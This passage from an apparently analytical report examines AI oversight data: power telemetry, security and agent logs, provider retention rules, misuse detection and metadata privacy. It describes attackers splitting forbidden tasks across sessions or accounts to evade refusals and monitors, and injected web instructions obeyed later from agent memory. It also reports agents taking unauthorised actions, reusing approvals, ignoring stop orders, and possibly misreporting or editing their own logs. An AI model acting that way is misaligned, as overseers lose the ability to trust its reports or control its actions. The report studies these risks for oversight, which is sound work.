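Protecting secrets is a reason to use the least detailed power readings that are sufficient for oversight. If a few readings a second from the site's main cable are enough to detect a large training run, millions of readings from each chip would expose more secrets for little benefit. Chip readings are easier to justify when inspectors suspect that a training run is being disguised in a way the site meter would miss.

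Cruzes describes another way to limit the exposure, which is to attach usage rules to each telemetry stream. The rules specify who may see which measurements, for how long, at what geographic detail and for which automated purposes. For example, an operator could share the carbon intensity of its electricity for a whole region, so others can schedule work when power is clean, but withhold each site's power draw and mix of workloads. Software would enforce the rules as data is transmitted, so protection would not depend only on contracts. Cruzes wants engineers to write the rules when they design the system, because formats and transport methods built for wide sharing are hard to change later.

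For AI oversight, the rules on a site's power trace might let an inspector run a training detector and keep the readings for a day, while the utility received 15-minute totals and the public received an annual total. This would prevent casual reuse. But Cruzes developed the idea for companies that cooperate in running infrastructure, and an inspector and a suspected violator do not cooperate like this. If the operator writes the rules, it can withhold the readings that would expose a hidden training run. If the inspector receives the raw trace, the rules work only as long as the inspector's systems enforce them, and a later government could rewrite them.

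### Sustainability reports as an oversight tool

In their current form, the EU's reports can show authorities where the large data centres are, who operates them, how quickly their consumption is growing and which sites are too small for a very large training run. A regulator could use this information to decide where to inspect, but that would be a new purpose for confidential data that operators supplied for energy policy.

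The reports cannot show who was using the machines. In a colocation data centre, customers install their own servers in a shared building, and the operator may collect their figures anonymously. The reports also arrive late. If a developer trained a model from January to March 2026, the energy used would first appear in a report due in May 2027, within the site's total for 2026.

Detecting training, finding a hidden run or checking that a developer has stopped one would all require collecting new data. The rating scheme shows how easily new collection can be introduced under an existing name. According to DLA Piper, the Commission defended the scheme by saying it placed no additional burden on operators because it relied on "already reported data". But the July draft required measurements at each rack, which an operator without rack meters would have to start collecting. These measurements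 were still meant to assess energy efficiency, and they still produced only one number a year.

Requiring power traces would be a much bigger change. Two readings a second would replace one annual figure with about 63 million readings, enough detail to follow a developer's work from day to day. The Commission is already preparing further energy rules. ManagEnergy's *EU takes steps to rate and set minimum standards for data centres* (2026) reports that a public consultation on minimum performance standards ends on 14 December 2026 and that a legislative proposal is planned for the second quarter of 2027. If lawmakers want power traces for AI oversight, they should propose them openly for that purpose, not as a technical change to an efficiency report.

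## What security and abuse-monitoring logs contain

Power readings can show that a site is training a model, but not who is using a finished model or for what purpose. An overseer who wants to know that needs logs that tie each event to an account. AI companies and their customers already keep several such logs, which range from containing almost no private text to containing a great deal.

### Sign-ins, prompts and actions

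A security log records events that affect access, such as sign-ins, key creation and use, and permission changes, along with network addresses. It normally holds only metadata.

Providers keep abuse-monitoring logs to enforce their usage policies. OpenAI's logs may contain prompts, responses, and the output of classifiers that check the text for signs of harm.

An agent log records the activity of a program that takes actions as well as answering questions. Microsoft's *Observability for Generative AI and agentic AI systems*, a guide for companies that run such programs, recommends recording the identity behind each request, the time, an identifier for the run and the sources of any data the agent retrieved. It also recommends recording each use of a tool, such as a database query, with the tool's permissions and output.

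| Log | Typical fields | Possible entry in the bank's case |
|---|---|---|
| Security | Account or key, time, network address, change of permissions | The bank's key made a request from a new address at 03:12 |
| Abuse-monitoring | Prompt, response, classifier's category and score | A prompt about breaking into a server, scored as a likely attack |
| Agent | Agent, person it acts for, tool, data read, approval, result | A programmer's agent read a customer table after the programmer approved the query |

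Niemi, writing for the software company Elastic, notes that the exports from Anthropic's coding agent and Cowork cover errors, decisions to allow a tool, requests and costs, and that every event includes the user's email address. A company could use the same export to divide up its bill, look for intruders and check on the agent.

### How long providers keep prompts and responses

Providers differ mainly in whether they store all traffic or only suspicious traffic. The table gives the defaults in late 2026 for business customers who use a model through an API, an interface that lets one program call another. The cloud figures come from the documentation of Google Cloud, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services (AWS). AWS's *Data retention* explains the settings for Bedrock, its rental service for models, and *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* lists the models with special rules.

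| Provider | What it stores for abuse monitoring by default | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Prompts and responses | Up to 30 days |
| Anthropic | Prompts and responses, though its pages differ | Up to 30 days, or 2 years if flagged |
| Amazon Bedrock | Nothing for most models; flagged traffic for most OpenAI models | Up to 30 days |
| Google Cloud | Prompts that its classifiers find suspicious | Up to 90 days |
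| Microsoft Foundry | A sample of prompts and responses from use that looks abusive | No period stated |

Bedrock and Google Cloud make an exception for Anthropic's strongest models and store all traffic to them for up to 30 days, under a rule Anthropic introduced in June 2026.

Anthropic describes its default retention of API data in two ways. According to *How long do you store my organization's data?*, the company deletes API inputs and outputs within 30 days. According to *API and data retention*, it does not retain conversation content by default, except for its strongest models. Customers would have to check their contracts to see which description applies.

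Anthropic may also keep classifier scores for flagged chats for up to seven years, five years longer than it keeps the chats. In those last five years, a score could still mark a customer as a rule-breaker, but nobody could check it against the chat.

Google exempts customers with a negotiated master agreement from its ordinary prompt logging, so large firms may face less monitoring than small ones. Microsoft's current page gives no retention period. In *Azure OpenAI Data Retention Privacy 2025*, Singh (2025), a Microsoft employee, told a customer it was up to 30 days.

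These defaults can change quickly. In April 2026, AWS described abuse detection on Bedrock as fully automated. The system checked classifier results for repeated misuse, without storing prompts or responses or letting staff read them. By November, Amazon was storing flagged traffic for most OpenAI models and could let staff review content sent to Anthropic's strongest models. Amazon was now collecting data it had not collected before, although the service and its stated purpose were the same.

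### What zero data retention leaves behind

Some customers can get approval for modified abuse monitoring, which at OpenAI keeps nearly all customer content out of the abuse-monitoring logs. Zero data retention does the same. OpenAI also keeps "application state", the data a feature needs to work, such as the earlier turns of a conversation. One of its main interfaces stores responses there for at least 30 days by default. Zero data retention turns this storage off, but modified abuse monitoring does not, so a customer with only the modified setting may still have its prompts stored in application state.

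Microsoft's version of modified abuse monitoring stops human review and the storage of data for that review. Software may still check each prompt as it arrives, but Microsoft warns that detection may be less accurate without human review. Customers can confirm the change in their account settings, where "ContentLogging" is set to "false".

Zero data retention also has exceptions. OpenAI keeps images that its classifier identifies as possible child sexual abuse material so that a person can review them. It may also notify a customer in writing that certain models no longer qualify for zero retention, if this is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks. It can then keep and read that customer's flagged content. Anthropic may keep flagged inputs and outputs for up to two years even under a zero-retention contract. In the bank's case, the developer might therefore still have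 the thief's prompts if a classifier flagged them.

The bank's zero-retention contract may not cover every feature either. Anthropic's batch service, which processes many requests together, keeps data for 29 days. Anthropic tells customers not to rely on its API to block features outside the contract, so a programmer at the bank could cause prompts to be stored by using the batch service. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention* tells customers to take separate steps in several areas to achieve zero retention.

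Even where none of these exceptions applies, a lot of metadata remains. The controls on content do not remove what OpenAI calls "system data", which covers account details, profiles of the people who use the service directly, usage statistics, billing information and support requests. Anthropic keeps the results of its safety classifiers even under zero data retention. These results are metadata in form, but they reveal something about what the user wrote, so a record that an account triggered a self-harm classifier at 2 a.m. is sensitive even without the prompt.

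### The stolen key without its prompts

Suppose the bank's programmers normally send about 2,000 requests a day with their key, from two office addresses and almost never at night. One Saturday at 3 a.m., someone starts sending 2,000 requests an hour with the same key from a hosting company abroad. Microsoft's guide advises companies to establish what normal use looks like and set alerts for departures from it. This traffic should set off several alerts, but its volume, hour and source could each have a harmless cause.

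| Sign | Possible harmless cause | What would help to settle it |
|---|---|---|
| New location | The bank has moved some work to a rented server | The bank's list of servers |
| Requests up 24-fold | A planned test, or a program stuck in a loop | The programmers' schedule and error records |
| Night-time use | A contractor in another time zone | Staff records |
| Many refused requests | The bank is testing its own defences | The prompts, or the testers' confirmation |

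The developer can see the thief's addresses and the bank knows its own plans, so the two could probably find out with a phone call whether the traffic was the bank's. If it wasn't, the bank could cancel the key and issue another. Acting on incomplete evidence is justified because a mistaken cancellation would interrupt the programmers' work for only a few hours.

But the security team could not tell from the addresses, hours and volume whether it was seeing an attack on hospitals or the resale of cheap access, so it would not know whether to warn possible victims. A classifier score would narrow the possibilities, but a legitimate security tester might get a high score too.

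### Why security work is close to safety oversight

Security logs are closer to safety oversight than billing or energy records because security staff already use them to look for opponents who hide, change methods and return under other names, as someone misusing an AI model might. Accountants use billing records to find unpaid or mistaken charges, and energy engineers use energy records to find waste. Security staff also compare logs from different systems, preserve evidence, suspend accounts and reconstruct incidents, and many companies have people on call to do this at night.

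Some security guidance already treats security monitoring and abuse monitoring as one job. *Recording Agent and Model Activity, Tool Invocation, and Prompt Chains*, part of an AI security guide from the American research organisation RAND, covers the search for signs of "dual-use" activity, meaning work with both peaceful and harmful applications. It refers readers to ordinary commercial monitoring products for this search, including Microsoft's software for spotting risky employees. But it does not explain what a dual-use pattern looks like in a log, which is the part security staff are least likely to know. An analyst who can recognise a stolen password may not know whether a question about viruses is routine biology.

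### Authorised users and agents

Security logs are also designed mainly to catch intruders. A bank programmer who uses the model to plan an attack on another firm signs in from the usual desk, at the usual time, with a valid key. Software for spotting risky employees can help if the programmer starts behaving differently, for instance by downloading far more data than before. But if the dangerous requests fit the programmer's usual work pattern, the metadata will probably look normal.

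An agent can also do harm while using valid permissions. Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, cite tests in which agents often produced the right result but also took an unauthorised action. They also describe how an agent can use one approval several times. Suppose a programmer at the bank allows an agent to make one payment. The agent pays, crashes, restarts and pays again with a new single-use token. A security log would contain two valid payments, and a reviewer could spot the mistake only if the log also identified the approval and counted its uses.

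Shah and Kathrotia want each record to include which component acted, what permission it relied on, where its information came from and which person or organisation was responsible. When one agent passes work to another, the log should record the task and the permissions passed with it. Anthropic's coding agent does part of this in its optional detailed traces, which group a helper agent's actions under the agent that started it. But when several employees use Claude through a shared identity in a chat channel, the log's user fields do not reliably identify who made the request.

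An agent might read a web page with a hidden instruction, save the instruction to its memory and obey it a week later. A log of tool calls alone would contain the harmful action but not what led to it. Shah and Kathrotia tested records that cover more than tool calls on 240 simulated runs, half of them with planted faults. They traced 98.3% of the faults to the right step, compared with 16.7% from tool calls alone. They designed both the faults and the record format, so the advantage may be smaller in real use.

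An agent with permission to edit files might also be able to edit its own log. Shah and Kathrotia propose having the software around the model write the records, since the model may misreport what it did, and storing them where the agent cannot change them. Each record includes a hash of the previous record, which is a short fingerprint computed from its data, so changing or deleting an entry breaks the chain of hashes. A company that can rewrite the whole store could still alter records undetected, so an outside regulator would need a further safeguard, such as regularly receiving copies of the latest hash.

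### Keeping text out of the log

Engineers can reduce what a log exposes by leaving out content unless someone chooses to record it. OpenTelemetry's rules for AI calls include the model's name, token counts and a conversation identifier in the ordinary record, but make prompts, responses and system instructions optional, with a warning that they may contain personal or other sensitive information. Anthropic's coding agent redacts prompts, the details of tool requests and the text that tools return, with a separate setting for each. GitLab's *LLM logging*, instructions for the software company's developers, forbids logging users' inputs or complete prompts without explicit permission. On GitLab's public site, a switch can turn on detailed logging for particular users, so engineers can investigate one person's problem without recording everyone.

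Other products record both inputs and outputs by default. AI SDK, a toolkit for building AI applications, does so once a developer has connected it to a telemetry system. Anthropic's Cowork also exports both by default, but Anthropic's coding agent does not. A bank whose office staff use Cowork and whose programmers use the coding agent could therefore have a detailed record of what the office staff asked and almost no text from the programmers, even if it never decided to monitor office staff more closely.

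If a log leaves out content, investigators can't recover the earlier text by turning content logging on after an incident. As a compromise for agents, Shah and Kathrotia propose keeping identifiers, hashes and pointers to the full text in the main log, and the text itself in a separate store that is encrypted or open to only a few people. Their records averaged 524 bytes, so a run with 1,000 recorded steps would need about half a megabyte, plus the separate store.

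Hashes allow some checks without anyone reading the underlying data. If the bank's agent read a customer list and then uploaded a file, matching hashes would show that the two were identical. An ordinary hash gives weak protection to something short, such as an account number, because an attacker can hash every possible number until one matches. Shah and Kathrotia therefore suggest keyed hashes, which also require a secret key to compute.

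But pointers only move the text to a second store, and whoever controls that store can still read it or hand it over. Pointers can also lengthen retention. If an agent saves something from a conversation to its long-term memory, Shah and Kathrotia would keep the relevant conversation history for as long as the memory lasts, so that an investigator can trace its source. When an agent operates a computer through its screen, a hash cannot replace the screenshots, because an investigator may need to see them. For these, Shah and Kathrotia suggest storing only the relevant part of the image or removing personal details first.

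A provider that stores text can still limit who reads it. Microsoft's reviewers can see prompts and responses only if its system has flagged them or they belong to a suspicious pattern. Reviewers must use secure computers to look up specific requests, with a manager's approval each time, and those who review content from models deployed in the European Economic Area must work there. These rules restrict Microsoft's employees, but a court could still order the company to hand over the stored text, and anyone who broke into the store could still get it.

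## What misuse detection needs from logs

How much stored text a provider needs depends on what it is trying to detect. It can refuse a single dangerous request without storing anything, but it may need every prompt and response from the past month to work out what an intruder did in that time.

### Four detection tasks

| Task | Least data that is enough | How long to keep it | When it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
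| Block one harmful request | The request and the conversation around it | No storage after the reply | Each request looks harmless on its own |
| Spot a pattern in one account | Account identifier, times, and a classifier result or short description of each request | Days or weeks | One person uses several accounts, or several people share one |
| Link several accounts | Identifiers they share, such as payment cards or network addresses | As long as a banned user might return | The accounts have nothing visible in common |
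| Reconstruct an incident | Prompts, responses and tool use | From the first misuse until discovery | Discovery comes after deletion |

A provider that only wants to block harmful requests has to examine every request as it arrives, but can discard it once the model has replied. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, built a small classifier that reads a running model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally, at every token. In a test with 64 simultaneous users and an extra chip for the classifier, it slowed the model's output by only 0.6%. The training examples came from automated attack tests and outside vendors, so a provider may not need its customers' logs to build one.

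The provider must be able to link requests from the same account to spot a pattern in them. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) recommends looking for near-copies of prompts that the model has already refused, and for sudden shifts from ordinary questions to running code or opening sensitive data. Finding near-copies requires some record of what the earlier prompts meant. The provider could store numerical summaries instead of the text, but a summary good enough to match two prompts also reveals something about both.

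A banned user can open another account. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report on operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, describes one person in Bangladesh who rotated through 29 accounts to produce fake news. Linking such accounts depends more on identifiers than on prompts, but it can also include accounts used for harmless activity. Anthropic linked nine accounts to a group in Russia that was writing software for armed drones, and eight of those accounts contained only ordinary freelance work.

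When a provider discovers an attack, it may want to find out which organisations the attacker reached and warn them. This usually requires content going back to the start of the attack, so the retention window needs to cover the time the attack went unnoticed. It does not also need to cover the investigation, because the provider can stop deleting a suspect account's data as soon as it notices the account.

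### The case for looking across requests

Anthropic and OpenAI both argue that the most serious misuse often becomes visible only when someone looks at many requests together. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, which introduced the 30-day rule of June 2026, gives the example of a user who tries hundreds of slightly different wordings of a prompt until one gets past the safeguards. It also mentions espionage and extortion campaigns, in which individual requests may look like routine technical work.

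OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) also covers users who coordinate across accounts or disguise a threat as routine research, and dangerous behaviour by the model itself, such as an agent that keeps acting after its user has told it to stop. A monitor that checked only the agent's latest step could miss this, because the step might be harmless if the user had not told the agent to stop.

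In *Measuring Harmfulness of Computer-Using Agents* (2025), all four monitors tested caught a smaller share of harmful tasks when an agent was operating a computer than when a user typed an ordinary malicious prompt, probably because a single click or keystroke carries too little context. But most of the missing context would be in the same session, so this result does not justify keeping data for weeks.

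The companies' argument supports linking requests, but not necessarily storing their full text. A provider could link classifier results, times and network addresses and discard the rest. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* that both companies are building systems that analyse related requests without showing the text to their staff, and that Anthropic's reached public beta in November 2026.

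### What led to discovery in real cases

Anthropic's threat reports allow a partial test of the argument. The table covers six cases, all but the first from the September 2026 report. The last column gives a judgement based on the published details.

| Case | What led to discovery | How long it had run | Would metadata have been enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage by a Chinese state-sponsored group | Sustained activity | Not disclosed | For the automation, yes; for the espionage and its victims, no |
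| Virus research through a covert platform | One blocked request | Not disclosed | No |
| About 70 fake news sites | Near-identical articles published within three minutes | Apparently several months | No, but public web pages gave it away |
| Attacks using stolen customer keys | Not disclosed | About three weeks in one case, a month in another | For the theft, probably; for the victims, no |
| Virus research through resold access | Not disclosed, but logins led to a known account farm | Days | For the resale, yes; for the research, no |
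| Use of Claude's answers to train Alibaba's models | Metadata and classifiers, Anthropic's usual methods for such campaigns | Up to three months | Largely |

The espionage case fits the companies' argument best. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes attacks on about 30 organisations. The operators divided the work into technical tasks that each looked legitimate, and told the model that they worked for security firms testing defences. Anthropic eventually detected the activity in mid-September 2025 because it was sustained, then spent ten days mapping the operation, banning accounts and notifying victims. The company did not say when the campaign began or which record led to the detection, so outsiders cannot tell how much log history was needed.

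A provider could have noticed two strong signs of misuse from metadata, without storing any prompts. At its peak, the group sent several requests a second, far more than a person could type. The model also took in much more data than it wrote out, which Anthropic treats as evidence that it was analysing stolen information. But a company using the model to test its own systems or sort its own files might produce the same pattern, and only the content could identify the organisations under attack.

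The first virus case fits the argument less well, because the discovery began with one request. In May 2026 a classifier blocked an application for funding to alter a virus in ways that could make it more dangerous. The work was planned for a military research institute, so Anthropic investigated and found a platform that gave dozens of researchers covert access to its models. Anthropic does not claim that the scientists meant harm.

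Anthropic has a better argument for retention in the rest of the case. The platform sent its users' requests through a service with zero data retention. Its developers returned within days of the ban, and its users kept reaching Claude through partners that offered zero retention. Live classifiers could still block individual requests there, but investigators could not read the exchanges later.

In two other cases, the evidence within single requests seems stronger than Anthropic suggests in its summary. A Russian buyer of goods with both civilian and military uses had Claude write briefings that openly described evading European trade controls, although Anthropic emphasises that each request seemed mundane. In the other case, AI personas on a network of more than 20 dating apps wrote to at least 25,000 people over two weeks, while the service claimed to be entirely human. The operator's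 instructions told the personas never to disclose that they were automated, which is at least a reason to look more closely, although Anthropic says the deception was not visible inside any exchange.

Metadata was most useful for finding resold access. In the second virus case in the table, a new account exchanged tens of thousands of messages in a few days for more than a dozen unrelated customers. Its operator logged in through proxies (relay computers) that a banned group of accounts had also used. One customer had drafted a complete grant application in about an hour, and the classifiers had allowed it. Metadata could expose the reseller but could not distinguish this customer from the others.

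Sometimes the first clue came from outside the company. A group that tracks Russian influence operations told Anthropic about a propaganda network in the Central African Republic. A tip from OpenAI about an operator who had returned to OpenAI's platform led Anthropic to a campaign in Kenya. A provider can act on such a tip with much less routine monitoring, as long as its records let it find the right account.

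These cases are a biased sample, because Anthropic chose them for being notable or new and no company can publish the cases it missed. The sample supports a weaker claim than the companies make: a single request or an outside tip can start an investigation, but investigators generally need linked records to learn how large an operation is and who runs it.

### Rare misuse and false alarms

Linking requests can also reduce false alarms. Because malicious users are rare, most of the cases that even a good detector flags may be harmless. The share of flags that are correct depends on the base rate (the share of all cases that are malicious), the detector's sensitivity (the share of malicious cases it catches) and its false-positive rate (the share of harmless cases it flags). The figures in this table are hypothetical.

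| | Checking each request | Checking each account |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 100,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Malicious | 100 | 100 |
| Caught at 90% sensitivity | 90 | 90 |
| False-positive rate | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| False alarms | About 100,000 | About 100 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 90 ÷ 100,090 ≈ 0.09% | 90 ÷ 190 ≈ 47% |

If a reviewer spent five minutes on each flagged request, the first detector would require more than 8,000 hours of review to find 90 malicious requests. The second would require 190 hours, even if the reviewer spent an hour on each flagged account.

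Most of the improvement comes from the higher base rate, which rises from one in a million requests to one in 10,000 accounts. With the same 0.1% false-positive rate as the request detector, the account detector would raise about 1,000 false alarms, and 8% of its flags would be correct. Lowering the request detector's false-positive rate to 0.01% would still produce 10,000 false alarms, and fewer than 1% of its flags would be correct. But the base rate rises this much only because the 100 malicious requests come from 100 different accounts. If one account had sent them all, the base rate would still be one in a million.

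The provider also has to achieve the lower false-positive rate. Suppose every account sends 100 requests and the provider applies the request detector to each one. If it flagged every account with at least one alarm, it would wrongly flag about 95,000. If it waited for three alarms, it would wrongly flag only about 150 and still have a 95% chance of catching an account that sent four harmful requests. This calculation assumes that errors are independent, but real false alarms cluster. For example, a legitimate security tester might set off dozens in an afternoon.

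To count alarms, a provider needs to keep only an account identifier, a time and a classifier result for each flagged request. Anthropic already keeps classifier results under zero data retention. The loss of privacy comes mainly from investigating flagged accounts. More than half of the accounts flagged in the hypothetical example belong to innocent customers, so someone should check before banning anyone, either by asking the customers or by reading their prompts.

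Current detectors may produce many more false alarms than this. Alfano and colleagues set their classifier to flag at most 5% of the harmless agent sessions in a validation set. At that setting, it caught 93.1% of harmful passages, compared with 72.7% for a monitor that used a separate language model to read the text. If it flagged 5% of harmless sessions from real customers, a million of them would produce 50,000 false alarms. The real rate could be lower, because harmless test sessions may be harder to classify than ordinary traffic. A flag from this classifier may be enough to trigger a second automatic check, but not to justify a ban.

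The base rate of misuse is unknown. Anthropic banned 832 accounts for breaking its rules on cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, after finding them through automated safeguards and investigations. That count excludes accounts the company missed, and calculating even a minimum rate would require dividing it by the number of active accounts.

### Harmful tasks in harmless pieces

Counting alarms works only if individual requests set them off. A user can avoid setting them off by splitting a forbidden task into parts that look innocent, requesting each separately and combining the results elsewhere. Isak and Dressman (2026), in *Magnet*, measured how much this helps. They gave nine models two forbidden tasks, one involving online fraud and the other a weapon. They presented the parts to each model in three ways, which were a single prompt, successive messages in one conversation,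 and separate sessions with no shared history. They ran each combination of model, task and presentation 20 times, or 1,080 runs in all, and counted a run as successful if it produced at least half of what the task required.

| How the model received the task | Success rate |
|---|---|
| One prompt | 18.7% |
| Several messages in one conversation | 26.0% |
| Separate sessions | 37.4% |

Splitting the task across sessions doubled the success rate and led to fewer refusals, though it made no meaningful difference for Gemini 2.5 Pro or GPT-5.4. Anthropic describes a similar pattern in practice. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from an Iranian malware developer, but its safeguards were less consistent when the developer spread the work over smaller sessions.

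A provider could save a summary of each user's history and ask a classifier to judge it. Isak and Dressman tested this approach among others on 336 scenarios and found that it became less accurate when harmless sessions diluted the evidence or when an attacker filled the history with duplicates. They propose a checklist for each user instead. Experts list the components of each known type of attack, and software ticks a component when the user obtains it. The test is:

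components obtained ÷ components required ≥ chosen threshold

Suppose an attack requires five components and the system raises an alert once a user has obtained 80% of them. A user who obtains one new component a week would trigger the alert in the fourth week, even though no single session contained more than one. Repeated or harmless sessions would not change the result. The provider would need to keep only five yes-or-no entries for that user, not a month of conversations.

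That greatly reduces the stored text, but the ticks are permanent. A web developer who builds login pages and email tools for a living could slowly complete much of a fraud checklist, and this becomes more likely the longer the provider keeps the ticks. Experts can list only the attacks they have thought of, and if they add a component later, the provider cannot check old sessions for it without the text. A customer contesting an alert would also need some record of what the model produced.

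*Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks* (2026) proposes a method that requires more data. It searches the history for earlier queries that seem to serve the same hidden goal as the new one, then classifies the queries together. The researchers acknowledge that this would mean keeping and searching sensitive histories, and they present the method as a way to choose cases for review, not as a complete defence. They had no access to real companies' logs, so they could not estimate how often people misuse models by splitting tasks across sessions. A provider's need to monitor across sessions depends partly on that frequency.

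Monitoring across conversations can also miss misuse. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) tested a monitor that looked for groups of related harmful questions in many separate conversations. The monitor reduced misuse, but attackers often still evaded it by splitting up the task.

Misuse is harder to detect when an attacker spreads it across accounts rather than across sessions. Isak and Dressman assumed that each attacker used one account. Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, dropped that assumption and tested ten ways of deciding which requests to block. They used 91 harmful tasks and 11,393 innocent requests for the same kinds of help. No method stopped the attacks while wrongly blocking no more than 1% of these innocent requests and 0.5% of unrelated traffic.

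Sun and colleagues showed mathematically that even a defender with the complete history of requests cannot tell whether apparently unrelated users are combining their answers elsewhere. They conclude that the provider also needs something like reliable links between identities or a cost for opening new accounts. Better identity checks may therefore help more against split tasks than keeping logs for longer, although they would create sensitive records of their own.

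Grouping by account can also combine several people's requests into one history. In the bank's case, the thief and the programmers share a key, so an account-level detector would evaluate their requests together. A French-speaking hacker in Anthropic's report exploited this by rotating stolen keys so that the attacks blended in with the owners' normal traffic. The provider would have to separate the users by network address, hours of use or writing style, which means analysing the bank's programmers more closely to find the thief.

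### Seven, 30 or 90 days

Anthropic has given reasons for keeping prompts, but its main public explanations do not include why it chose 30 days. In its retention policy, it leaves the threat model to a separate white paper. In the later announcement of its new monitoring system, it says only that providers must store data for "a meaningful period of time". Thirty days is also OpenAI's usual maximum, so Anthropic may have chosen it partly because it is customary in the industry.

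The best evidence for a particular retention window would be the time between the start of misuse and its discovery. The next table shows how much of an operation's history would remain on the day of discovery if the provider deleted all prompts at the end of the window. The six-month case is hypothetical.

| Time before discovery | 7-day window | 30-day window | 90-day window |
|---|---|---|---|
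| Three weeks | 33% | 100% | 100% |
| 30 days | 23% | 100% | 100% |
| Six months | 4% | 17% | 50% |

The first two rows match the stolen keys in Anthropic's report, if the thefts were discovered when the keys were last used. METR's stolen key was also in use for three weeks. These cases fit a 30-day window well, but three thefts are very little evidence. They may also be unrepresentative, because a company that deletes most prompts after 30 days will find it harder to notice or describe an operation that lasted longer.

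The fake news network suggests that some investigations do take longer. Anthropic dates the first signs to 11 September 2025, but the report covers operations the company disrupted from December onward, so the ban apparently came at least 11 weeks later. By then, a 30-day log would no longer have contained the original requests. However, the articles were still on the web, and Anthropic could have preserved the account's data once it identified the account.

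Finding misuse also requires less history than reconstructing it. A seven-day window would have kept a week of each thief's traffic, which is probably enough to notice a stolen key, but it would have lost the earlier weeks, including records of the first victims. That loss is a fairly weak argument for keeping logs for 30 days if the main aim is to stop misuse quickly, and a much stronger one if the provider intends to warn everyone affected.

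Each extra day of storage also exposes more innocent text. At 2,000 requests a day, the bank's programmers would have about 14,000 prompts in storage with a seven-day window, 60,000 with 30 days and 180,000 with 90 days. When Anthropic examined 30 days of activity associated with institutions in adversarial states, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

Companies could use data they already have to test how much history their detectors need. Anthropic may keep flagged content for up to two years, so it could take confirmed cases, hide all but the last seven, 30 or 90 days of data before discovery, and run its detectors again. It could publish the share of cases found and the number of false alarms for each window without releasing any customer's text. The test would omit operations that nobody had discovered, but it would show whether the detectors use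 the older data.

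## What logs reveal about the people and firms in them

The privacy risk of each extra field in a log, and each extra day of storage, depends on what someone could learn from it. Some metadata fields reveal little, but others reveal far more than companies and governments often assume.

### Telephone records

US law lets government agencies obtain telephone metadata more easily than the content of calls, partly on the assumption that metadata is not sensitive. Jonathan Mayer, Patrick Mutchler and John Mitchell of Stanford University tested that assumption with a phone app that copied volunteers' call and text logs, which included the numbers, times and lengths but not the words (Stanford News, *Stanford computer scientists show telephone metadata can reveal surprisingly sensitive personal information*, 2016).

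*The secret things you give away through your phone metadata* (Akpan, 2016) describes a study of 823 adults' phone metadata, covering 251,788 calls and about 1.2 million texts. Using Facebook, Yelp and Google Places, the researchers identified the owners of 32% of 30,000 randomly chosen numbers. With a $19.95 public-records service and 70 minutes of Google searches, the share reached 82%. They also identified volunteers' romantic partners from the volume of calls with 80% accuracy.

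Some of the logs were easy to interpret once the researchers knew who owned the phone numbers. One volunteer had called a cardiology group, a drugstore and the hotline for a heart-rhythm monitor, and the researchers confirmed that the volunteer had an irregular heartbeat. They correctly inferred that another volunteer had bought a semiautomatic rifle. A third had a long early-morning call with her sister and called a Planned Parenthood clinic several times two days later. The researchers looked for such patterns in a small selection of the volunteers, so the study shows that sensitive inferences are possible but not how often they would be wrong.

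A phone log is revealing mainly because it shows who was on the other end of each call. An agent's log has similar information because it lists the tools and websites the agent used, while ordinary chatbot metadata doesn't, since every request goes to the same company. If an agent at the bank spent three weeks opening one company's accounts, its court filings and a site for sharing merger documents, a reader could guess that the bank was working on a takeover without seeing the prompts.

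### The size and timing of encrypted traffic

Someone without access to any logs can still collect metadata from the network. Chatbots encrypt their traffic, but encryption barely changes the length of a message. A model produces its answer one token at a time, and many services send each piece as soon as it is ready. An internet provider, or whoever runs the local Wi-Fi, can therefore record the size and timing of each encrypted piece.

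McDonald and Bar Or (2025), two Microsoft researchers, tested in *Whisper Leak* whether this sequence reveals the topic. They wrote 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal and put each to 28 models 100 times, along with 11,716 unrelated questions. They trained classifiers on 80 of the versions and tested them on the other 20. They scored the classifiers on how well they found the target topic without raising false alarms, with 100% as perfect. The best classifier scored above 98% for 12 of the models and 71% for the most resistant one.

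They then projected the results to a network with 10,000 other conversations for each one about money laundering. For 17 models, an eavesdropper could catch 5% to 20% of the target conversations with no false alarms. Microsoft's *Whisper Leak* (2025), the company's public summary, warns that these figures are projections from limited data. The warning is important. When the eavesdropper tries to catch half of the target conversations, the projected share of correct flags for several models drops from 100% to 10.5%. One false alarm among about 2,340 harmless test questions would be enough to cause this:

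0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 10,000/2,340) ≈ 10.5%

A projected precision of 100% therefore means that the classifier made no mistakes in a test of roughly that size, which is too small to measure an error rate of one in 10,000.

OpenAI and xAI fixed the problem in August 2025, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. Other providers declined or did not reply. OpenAI and Microsoft now add random text of varying length to each piece of a response. In a test on one model, this lowered the score only from 97.5% to 92.9%. Microsoft considers the remaining weakness impractical to exploit, but McDonald and Bar Or warn that better attacks could change that.

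The size and timing of the packets in a response reveal much more about the prompt than their total volume does. In *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026) tried to classify prompts into six kinds, such as summaries, code and mathematics. They were right 67% of the time using packet size and timing and 37% using only total volume, compared with 17% for guessing. A billing log that records one token count per request is much closer to the total volume than to the packet sequence.

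Network traffic can also reveal what a team of agents is doing. Pouryousef and colleagues used the traffic of all the agents in a team to identify which of ten kinds of task it was doing, including contract analysis and bug fixing. They were right about 85% of the time, and 67% to 78% of the time when they used the traffic of a single agent. But this was a laboratory test in which every agent used the same small model, and accuracy fell from 83% to 52% when the agents coordinated in a way that was not in the classifier's training data. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) adds that an observer on the network gets only a probable answer and cannot attribute the traffic to a particular program or user.

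### Totals that expose one person

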